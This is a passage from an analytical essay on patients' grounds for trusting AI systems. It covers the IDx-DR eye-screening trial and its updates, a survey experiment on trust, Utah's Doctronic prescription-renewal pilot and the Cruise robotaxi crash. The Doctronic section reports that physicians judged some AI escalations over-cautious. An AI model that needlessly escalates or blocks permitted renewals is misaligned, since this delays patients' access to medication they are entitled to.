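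The accuracy figures leave out 73 people who completed the trial, because the reading centre had not fully graded their photographs or the software found the photographs too poor. If the software had been wrong about everyone whom the readers did not grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. The paper reports no significant difference in race between the people it left out and the rest. Its own counts seem to conflict with this, since Black participants make up 47 percent of the 73 people left out and 28 percent of the 819 included, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The trial therefore leaves some doubt about how often the test would give Black patients a usable result.

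FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find it. This depends on patients coming back, and Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye exams. It also depends on a later test being able to find what an earlier one missed. In a separate study of 24 people, which FDA also reviewed, the software gave 23 of them the same answer on all ten repeats, so repeating the test the next day would rarely correct a miss. A test a year later helps mainly because the disease has had time to become more visible.

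The authorization also covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs from one model of camera. The label includes a warning that the test does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. A patient who thinks she has had a full eye exam has misunderstood what she agreed to, even if the software screened her perfectly for retinopathy.

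### Who answers for a missed case

The developer has accepted some responsibility for errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the developer, not the clinician, assumes liability by contract, and calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The arrangement makes sense for this test because the doctor who orders it never judges the photographs and may not be able to. It also gives the developer a financial reason to keep errors rare.

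For the patient, this is a reason for confidence more than for trust, and it has gaps. A contract between a developer and a clinic settles which of them pays a claim, but whether the patient has one depends on the law where she lives and on what she can prove. If she loses sight three years after a negative result, she may have to show that the disease was already visible in the photographs. The service logs each transaction, which could help her. But FDA's approval does not assure her that the developer would pay. In its letter clearing a later version, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the agency states that its device centre does not evaluate information about contract liability warranties.

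### When the software moves on from its trial

The trial tested one version of the software, which FDA's 2018 decision identifies as 2.0.0. The trial's results support a later version only so far as someone has good reason to think the changes did not matter.

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has changed the product several times. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* gives its current name as LumineticsCore. FDA cleared an update in June 2021. According to Innolitics' summary, the company provided no new clinical data for it. The company submitted software checks and a usability study, and cited the original trial as evidence of accuracy. That is reasonable if an update changes the screens that staff see but not the diagnosis.

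The update that FDA cleared in June 2022 went further by replacing the component that judges whether photographs are good enough to analyse. This changed which patients receive a diagnosis. The company compared the two versions on 850 participants from the original trial. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 87.69 percent for the new version and 87.37 percent for the old one, a difference of less than one person among the trial's 198 people with the disease. The share of people for whom the software could give a diagnosis fell from 96.35 to 95.18 percent.

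These figures give no reason to think the new version is worse, but they are weaker evidence than the trial was. The outside firm had barred the company from the trial's images only until the data were final. Unless someone kept withholding the images after that, the developers could have adjusted the new component to suit the same patients they would test it on. The 2022 update did make it a little easier to match a result to its evidence, because the clinic's screen now shows which version of the analysis software is running.

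A bigger change needed its own trial. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera that photographs a smaller area of the retina at lower contrast. The developer funded the trial, which enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites. Sensitivity was 81.5 percent and specificity 82.2 percent. The adapted system would miss about 185 of every 1,000 people with the disease, compared with about 128 for the original, so applying the 2018 figure to the new product would have significantly understated patients' risk of a missed diagnosis.

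The 2024 trial also showed how much a detection rate depends on the standard used to measure it. The software detected the disease in 97.3 percent of affected eyes when the standard was the judgment of the reading centre's experts, who viewed the same narrow photographs. When the standard was the wider photographs and the scan, it detected 79.6 percent. By that second standard, the experts detected 67.2 percent from the narrow photographs, because much of the disease lay outside the picture.

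Abràmoff and colleagues defend the less sensitive version by arguing that more clinics could afford it. They calculate that it would find more cases overall if it reached at least 1.07 times as many patients as the original, which is the ratio of the two sensitivities. That is a good argument for a health authority deciding which test to buy, but it doesn't apply to an individual patient who could have either test. She needs to know which one she is getting.

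FDA has been looking for a way to let such systems improve without a new application each time. Its 2018 decision already included a protocol specifying how large a change to IDx-DR would require a new submission. A predetermined change control plan goes further by letting FDA approve specified changes before the developer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 edition divides the methods into managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and updating the product. The guidance is not binding, but if FDA authorizes a plan with the device, the developer can make the listed changes without further submissions.

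FDA (2026) has since placed a whole type of radiology software with such plans in its middle risk class. The order cites patients' access to innovation and lighter regulatory burdens. The rule for these devices, eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, includes the planned changes in the device's design specifications.

Under a plan, FDA is partly approving a procedure for producing versions. A patient's grounds for relying on an updated version then depend on whether the plan's tests can catch a harmful change, and on whether the developer carries them out properly and acts on the results. FDA can judge the tests beforehand, but when it approves the plan it cannot know whether the developer will follow through. Unless somebody outside the company checks that work, the patient has to rely on the developer for it, much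 as passengers relied on Boeing when its regulator accepted the company's own findings about the 737 MAX.

Even an honest developer could follow a plan and end up with a worse product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan allows each update if its measured sensitivity is not significantly below the previous version's. A test on 200 people with the disease has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points when sensitivity is near 87 percent, so an update that lost 2 points would usually pass. Three such updates in a row could leave the product 6 points worse without failing a test. A plan can guard against this by comparing every version with the original and by setting a minimum sensitivity.

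### What 3,000 people chose

According to FDA's 2018 summary, the application for IDx-DR included no specific information on patients' perspectives. In an experiment reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight people give to performance, approval and the presence of a clinician. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis.

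Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits, which makes 36,000 visits in all. In each pair they chose the visit they would prefer, and they rated how far they would trust each diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5. Every visit cost the same and involved AI. Six attributes varied at random: how well the AI performed, what data its makers had trained it on, whether a clinician was present, and whether FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known US medical centre) or the local hospital had approved or certified it. Because the attributes varied independently, Bracic and colleagues could estimate the average effect of each one on the choice:

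| Attribute of the visit | Compared with | Effect on the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
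| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | 7.8 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 1 to 1.5 points either side of these figures. Since respondents had to choose one visit from each pair, the average visit had a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An effect of 18.4 points means that people chose visits with a clinician about 59 percent of the time and visits without one about 41 percent. Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern. The one notable exception was that performance at the level of a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two had nearly the same effect on choice.

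Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, with performance above a specialist's nearly three times as important as FDA approval. This comparison depends heavily on its starting point, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly offer. If the AI already matches a general practitioner, raising it above a specialist adds 13.4 points, not much more than the 11.1 for FDA approval. Improving it from a specialist's level to above that level adds only 7.7, about the same as a certificate from the local hospital. The largest step was from worse than a general practitioner to equal to one, so respondents seem to have cared most about avoiding a bad system.

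Adding the effects of FDA approval and local certification gives 18.9 points, which about offsets the 18.4 points that a visit loses when no clinician is present. The half-point difference is well within the margin of error. But this sum assumes that the effects are additive, and Bracic and colleagues say that their design cannot evaluate combinations of approvals. Someone who already knows that FDA has approved a system may care less about local certification, or may care more about it when there is no clinician to ask. Hospitals therefore should not use this calculation to justify replacing a doctor with the two approvals.

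Other reasons for caution are that the visits were hypothetical, a rash is a fairly mild problem, and the respondents were English speakers on an online panel, who may choose differently when they are ill. The effects are also averages, so 18.4 points could mean that most people mildly prefer to have a clinician there, or that a minority insist on one and the rest hardly care. A clinic would need to know which, because offering a doctor on request would satisfy the minority but not a mild preference that most people share.

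### Why a preference is not yet a warrant

The experiment told respondents how well the AI performed, as fact. Real patients have to learn this from someone, often the developer or a regulator that has examined the developer's evidence, so approval is one of the main ways they can find out about performance. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not independent in clinical practice. This makes the experiment's comparison between them partly artificial, since approval adds little for someone who already knows how accurate a system is. Approval still moved respondents by 11.1 points, so they may have doubted the stated performance, or valued approval for another reason, such as the prospect that somebody would deal with faults.

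Some of the preferences also fit poorly with what each attribute shows about a system. Local certification had the smallest effect of the three approvals, yet it is the only one that can show whether a system works in the patient's own hospital. Bracic and colleagues think it may be the most relevant to individual patients, though also the most vulnerable to a lack of resources. Respondents were also no less favorable to a system trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than to one whose training data they knew nothing about. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they had no information. But AI systems for skin conditions can be less accurate on some skin tones, so the disclosure gives a patient with dark skin a specific reason for doubt.

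The preference for a clinician is the hardest to assess. Bracic and colleagues used a clinician's presence to represent human oversight of the AI, but respondents read only that a clinician would be there. They may have wanted someone to check the diagnosis, or someone to talk to. Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, found both wishes in interviews at two English hospitals that had tried AI software for reading heart scans. The nine patients worried more than the clinicians or developers did that staff would accept the software's results without question. They also valued human support during a test that made most of them anxious. Nine patients, eight of them volunteers in a trial of the software, cannot show how common these views are, but they had encountered such a system in their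 own care.

A clinician can give patients the support they want without making the diagnosis more accurate. In Baillie and colleagues' study, clinicians considered themselves better at diagnosis than the software and followed their own judgment when the two disagreed. This protects patients if the clinicians really are better. But if the software is better than a specialist, a clinician who regularly overrules it will make some diagnoses worse, and patients will still feel reassured. Bracic and colleagues also warn that clinicians have limited ability to oversee medical AI, and that requiring a clinician would restrict its use where doctors are scarce and it might help most.

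Bracic and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients had little trust in health systems to use AI responsibly and protect them from harm. In another study they cite, respondents were much more likely to choose AI when it had been shown to be accurate or when their primary care clinician nudged them towards it. So a patient's view of an AI system partly reflects her view of the people who offer it.

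The experiment did not test whether respondents relied on the developer's trustworthiness. It never named the company behind the AI or varied its reputation, its record of honesty or its willingness to pay for mistakes. A respondent who would accept any FDA-approved system, whichever company made it, could therefore have given the same answers as one who would refuse any system from a company she distrusted.

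## Utah's prescription pilot: two state bodies disagree about an AI

Patients in Utah's prescription pilot can learn more about the company behind the AI than the respondents in that experiment could. Doctronic, a telehealth company, publishes its terms of service, and the state has published its contract with it. Patients can also learn that two state bodies disagree about whether the service should be running.

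The service renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A patient proves her identity, photographs her old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. The system compares her prescription with her record in Surescripts, a national prescription network, then either recommends the renewal or passes her case to a physician. At launch each renewal cost $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

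### Permission without approval

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), which can temporarily relax particular rules for a particular AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also take part.

Here that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, it is in force, because both agencies and the company signed it in October 2025. For twelve months, the Division will not enforce the licensing and telehealth rules that the system would otherwise break, as long as Doctronic follows its safety plan and keeps to a list of 192 drugs. The list includes common blood-pressure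 tablets such as amlodipine and lisinopril.

Under the agreement, the waiver is not an endorsement or approval of Doctronic's use of AI. Yet the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement of 6 January 2026, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, called the pilot the country's first "state-approved program" of its kind. A patient who read only the announcement could reasonably think that officials had found the system safe, when they had only judged its safety plan good enough for a trial.

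No federal regulator had examined the system either, whereas FDA had examined the test for diabetic eye disease. FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview. Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also has a medical degree, told the local radio station KUER that neither the federal nor the state checks that normally protect patients were in use (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*).

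### Who reviews a renewal in each phase

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah vouches for each renewal. In phase two, each renewal is sent on the strength of the system alone, and the physician can only correct mistakes afterwards. In phase three, most patients' renewals never reach a physician. The monthly sample is then evidence about the system in general, and a patient has to infer from it that her own renewal is sound.

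In all three phases, a pharmacist sees every renewal, labeled as coming from an AI system, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The prescription may also carry a physician's name, but after phase one that physician may not have reviewed the case. The agreement protects physicians who rely on the AI only by being the "named prescriber" and never deal with the patient.

At launch, Becker's, drawing on Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI would renew that class on its own. The signed agreement instead sets the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs and requires a second stage of full review between prior approval and sampling. The state's April 2026 letter to its Medical Licensing Board describes the phases correctly, in the same sequence as the agreement.

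However, the reported rule, though laxer in other respects, could have required more reviews before dispatch. The list has nine drug classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would have meant up to 2,250 reviews. The agreement requires prior review for only 250 patients across 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. If none of those patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1.2 percent, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the 300 renewals.

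The April letter also requires Doctronic to demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two can start, a safeguard the agreement lacks. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The AI office can enforce the letter's condition because it can add safeguards or end the agreement at any time, but a patient can't tell what result would count as failing.

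The review requirement in phase two is also uncertain. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the phase as a check on 10 percent of cases. But unless the state has amended the agreement, a physician must review every renewal for those 1,000 patients.

### The Board's letter and the state's reply

The Medical Licensing Board advises the Division on licensing medical practitioners. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewals are not routine, because each one is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions,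 and check that the drug still works. It warned that patients who go without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting financial motives override the duty to have medical professionals review such plans beforehand.

Board members had already questioned Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, at their March meeting. KUER reported that they were worried about particular drugs, liability, and renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the service deals directly with consumers and the choice belongs to the patient. The chair, Alan Smith, said he feared that nothing would happen until some patients had died.

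Boyd and the Division's director, Mark Steinagel, refused the next day. They argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care, because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state had adopted many of their suggestions, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. They denied that the state had any interest in the company's finances. They reminded the Board that its role is advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The department told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the Board.

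The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Prior review by a physician is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it does not justify the later phases, which remove that review and are the pilot's goal. The state's claim that experts vetted the pilot is also hard to assess, because the two directors did not name the experts or say whether those experts had recommended going ahead. The Board cited no data from the pilot and did not mention that physicians were approving every renewal.

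Outside experts mostly sided with the Board. Aaron thought the state should suspend and redesign the pilot, partly because he expected its methods to produce poor data. The American College of Physicians (2026) expressed concern in June and urged the Board to press for strong safeguards.

### The company's study and the first five months

Before the pilot, the main published evidence for the system was a study from Doctronic, co-written by its founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. It compared the AI with physicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent of the visits and the leading diagnoses in 81 percent. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Doctronic cites the 99.2 percent figure to patients on its page about the Utah service.

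That figure is weak evidence about renewals. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, while a renewal depends on how a long-term illness and its treatment have changed. The measure also seems lenient. The AI and the physician gave different leading diagnoses in 95 visits, but their treatment plans failed to match in only 4 of the 500 visits, so at least 91 of those 95 had plans that counted as matching.

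The state's data from the first five months of the pilot are more relevant, because they concern actual renewals. The percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
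| Escalated to a physician | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalated to a physician | Found this over-cautious | 8.7 |

Without prior review, the 6.5 patients in the second row would get their tablets even though a physician would have wanted more information first. In phase two, a physician would notice soon afterwards and could order a blood test, but the patient would already be taking the tablets. In phase three, a sample of 5 to 10 percent would include fewer than one of the 6.5, so about 60 such renewals per 1,000 requests would go out without a physician ever reviewing them.

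Most of those patients would probably come to no harm. The reviewing physicians wanted things such as a confirmatory lab result and had not necessarily concluded that the drug was wrong. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

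Doctronic also had a second physician review the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the AI's recommendations. That would leave about 2 requests in 100 where both had doubts. But this method can only raise the agreement rate, because second physicians did not review the 65.5 renewals per 100 requests that the first had accepted, and they might have objected to some of them.

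All these reviewers worked for Doctronic, so their check was not independent. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about an important symptom, the physician could miss it too, and the case would count as agreement. The sample was also small. If the figures came from 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 91 percent agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

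The over-cautious escalations delay patients who could have had their tablets at once. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, although the AI office is in no hurry for it to do so. Loosening the system would probably let through some of the 19 requests that physicians agreed were not ready for renewal, and the five-month figures would no longer describe the system in use.

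### Missing records and higher-risk drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) set out changes to the pilot about two weeks after the office refused to suspend it. One question was whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record. Surescripts records what pharmacies have dispensed, but it does not reliably include blood tests, blood-pressure readings or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office conceded much of the Board's argument about reassessment by accepting that the missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what the pilot does.

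The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. It argued that many ordinary renewals are also made with little information. It cited an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and worried that a strict requirement would shut out the people the service could help most. It also valued the data the pilot would produce, although the data would benefit future policy more than the patients who take the risk.

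The office also reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most, which is doubtful. The list includes metformin, and in the same memorandum the office gave kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of what a full record provides. The list also includes chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure tablet for which the office now wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

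The office also wanted Doctronic to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal and having them see a physician regularly. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these kinds of drugs, which had stayed on the list after experts reviewed it before launch. Officials later reported in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that one drug had been removed and that the requirements on health records had improved.

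### Which body a patient should defer to

The patient with the blood-pressure tablets can rely on the AI office and the Division for whether Utah permits the renewal, because they have the power to decide and the Board's objection does not cancel their permission. But that power does not show that they have medical insight, and the state has expressly declined to recommend the service to her.

The Board has better credentials on the medical question. The changes in May are also some evidence that its members' judgment was sound, since the state acted on concerns that its own vetting had left unresolved. The AI office knows more about how the pilot is performing because it receives Doctronic's monthly reports. Each body also has an interest that she should allow for. The AI office has to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and the Board's members belong to professions whose exclusive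 powers the waiver suspends.

The patient does not have to follow either body on everything. While a physician approves every renewal beforehand, the Board's medical objection is that this physician cannot see the patient or information such as a recent blood-pressure reading. The objection is weak in her case if her own doctor checked these things last month and nothing has changed, but strong if nobody has checked them for a year, and the state's data do not resolve it then.

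Her alternatives also matter. She loses little by following the Board if she can easily see her doctor, and Doctronic has to let her ask for a physician's review at any point. She has more to lose if following the Board would leave her without tablets, because missed doses can do harm. Even then she may have some time, since Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization.

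If the pilot enters phase two, she should reconsider, because the main argument in the state's April letter will no longer apply. By then the independent review of Doctronic's data, which the AI office has since begun, might give her a reason that depends less on trusting either body.

### A developer that disclaimed liability

While Doctronic was issuing prescriptions, its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renewed three drugs every month would pay $72 in six months, so she could recover at most $200 however badly an error injured her.

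At launch, by contrast, Oskowitz had told Politico that Doctronic's AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", and the company had bought malpractice insurance that held the system to a physician's standard. Liability insurance generally pays only what the insured party legally owes, so if a court had upheld the disclaimer, the insurance Doctronic advertised to patients might have been worth little to them.

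The clauses may be an oversight. Doctronic also runs a free chatbot that gives health information, where such clauses make more sense, and it may not have revised its terms when it began renewing prescriptions. That carelessness would still be a reason to doubt how thoroughly the company had thought through what it was taking on.

The state was also slow to act, setting out its objections in May, four months after announcing the pilot. Under the agreement, the waiver does not reduce an injured patient's legal remedies, but nothing in the agreement expressly stops Doctronic from limiting them in its own terms. The agreement also requires Doctronic to protect the AI office and the Division from claims arising from the pilot. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

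A disclaimer weakens the patient's confidence, even though it does not make a renewal less likely to be correct. The maker of the eye test, by contrast, accepted liability.

The AI office reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It asked the company to delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, to stop denying that renewals create a doctor–patient relationship, and to lift the cap on damages for renewal claims. It also asked for changes to related clauses, including one that barred users from relying on the service without prompt physician review.

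Doctronic has made some of these changes. The June 2026 version of its *Terms of Service* no longer applies the rule against relying on the service without a physician's review to Utah renewals. By November, the terms had a separate article for the Utah service, Article IV, which overrides the general terms where the two conflict. The state's slides list updates "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. None of this confirms that the malpractice disclaimer and the cap have gone, so a patient would need to check Article IV before counting on recovering her losses. The November terms also send most disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions unless the user opts out.

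### What patients are told, and the pilot in late 2026

Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must tell the patient who it is, that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data, and how to complain to the AI office. She must acknowledge this before continuing. The agreement does not require Doctronic to tell her which phase the pilot is in, how often physicians disagree with the AI, or that the state has not endorsed the service.

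Doctronic gives conflicting descriptions of the physician's role. It tells patients in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that a human physician does not need to approve each renewal, but calls the same renewals "physician-authorized" in its terms of service. On its home page, Doctronic describes itself as an AI doctor that does not practise medicine, beside a notice that its prescription renewals are live in Utah.

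The terms are accurate as long as a physician approves every renewal, but they would become false in phase two. A patient who had agreed to a physician-authorized renewal would not have agreed to one that no physician had seen, so Doctronic would have to change its terms and ask for her consent again.

The pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after the announcement. In October, a doctor had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The agreement's twelve months ended later that month, and the state could extend it once, by up to a year. Doctronic still offered the Utah service in its terms in November.

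Meanwhile, the state has moved closer to the Board. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with it. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reported that in October the state brought medical licensing officials into its AI policy process and announced a network of outside evaluators. The state also approved a second renewal service, from August AI, which covers about 148 drugs and has clearer liability provisions and third-party evaluation.

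Another new pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. According to Origo, its system may prescribe certain acne medicines to patients who have not had them before, with clinicians reviewing its prescriptions at first. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after people have accepted it, without the original degree of scrutiny. Nolla's pilot is not quite what she described, because it has its own agreement with the state. But Utah let an AI system start new treatments while Doctronic's pilot still had no results on renewals issued without prior review.

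## The Cruise robotaxi: a developer loses its permit over what it told the regulator

California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. By then, Cruise and its regulators were arguing about both what the car had done and what the company had told them.

Cruise needed permission from two state agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The CPUC had only that August authorized Cruise and its competitor Waymo to operate in San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration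 (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, doesn't issue these permits, but it requires companies to report crashes and can investigate defects.

### What the car did

In January 2024, Cruise filed two reports with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one about what the company had told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote the other about the crash.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against the signal. The collision threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake about a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

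The car's software then got the woman's position wrong. It chose how to respond to a collision from its latest tracking data on nearby objects. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and classified the crash as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision only made the car pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

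The car therefore paused for less than a tenth of a second and drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped when the software detected one wheel turning out of step with the others. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified a person under the car. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

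### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they briefed any officials. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in an internal channel with 77 employees that the car had moved after the impact. Managers discussed this at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. In notes from preparation for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything, and then answer questions.

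Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each body learned on 3 October:

| Official body | What happened on 3 October | When it got its own copy of the full video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor's Office | Video played over a poor connection; nobody discussed the dragging | It did not ask for more information |
| NHTSA | Video failed before the second movement; nobody mentioned it | The same afternoon |
| DMV | The two sides disagree about what the video showed; nobody mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
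| CPUC | Phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video played several times; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | They watched it at the meeting |

The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full video, though with connection problems, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer did not settle the matter. Ten days after the meeting, Cruise showed the DMV a different video, and an official objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The full video had nine camera views, so the DMV had probably seen at least the start of it, which favours Cruise's account.

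Even if the whole video played, nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and some officials may have looked away in shock. Two interviewees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had expressed relief afterwards that the DMV had not noticed.

The written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from its report on 3 October, and in a follow-up a week later it said it had nothing to add. It had left these reports mainly to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. Cruise did not report that the car had pulled the woman forward until its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

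Cruise staff had been telling reporters that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. At the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders considered correcting this account but decided against it. According to one participant, they thought that editing an agreed statement would hurt their credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the false account that afternoon, and several outlets published it.

### The suspension and the penalties

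The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the permit for commercial service, gives two grounds. The first is that the vehicles were not safe for public operation, because a car that moves off with a person underneath may be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The second is that Cruise misrepresented safety information when it failed on 3 October to disclose the movement, which the DMV says it learned of from another government agency. The order for the testing permit gives similar grounds. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

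Cruise stopped driverless service in San Francisco that day and in its other markets by the 27th. In November it recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA it had an update that would have kept the car still after the October collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and much of the senior leadership left the company.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It argued that Cruise would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October if it had meant to hide it from the DMV. This is a fair point about the meetings, but the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. State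 regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

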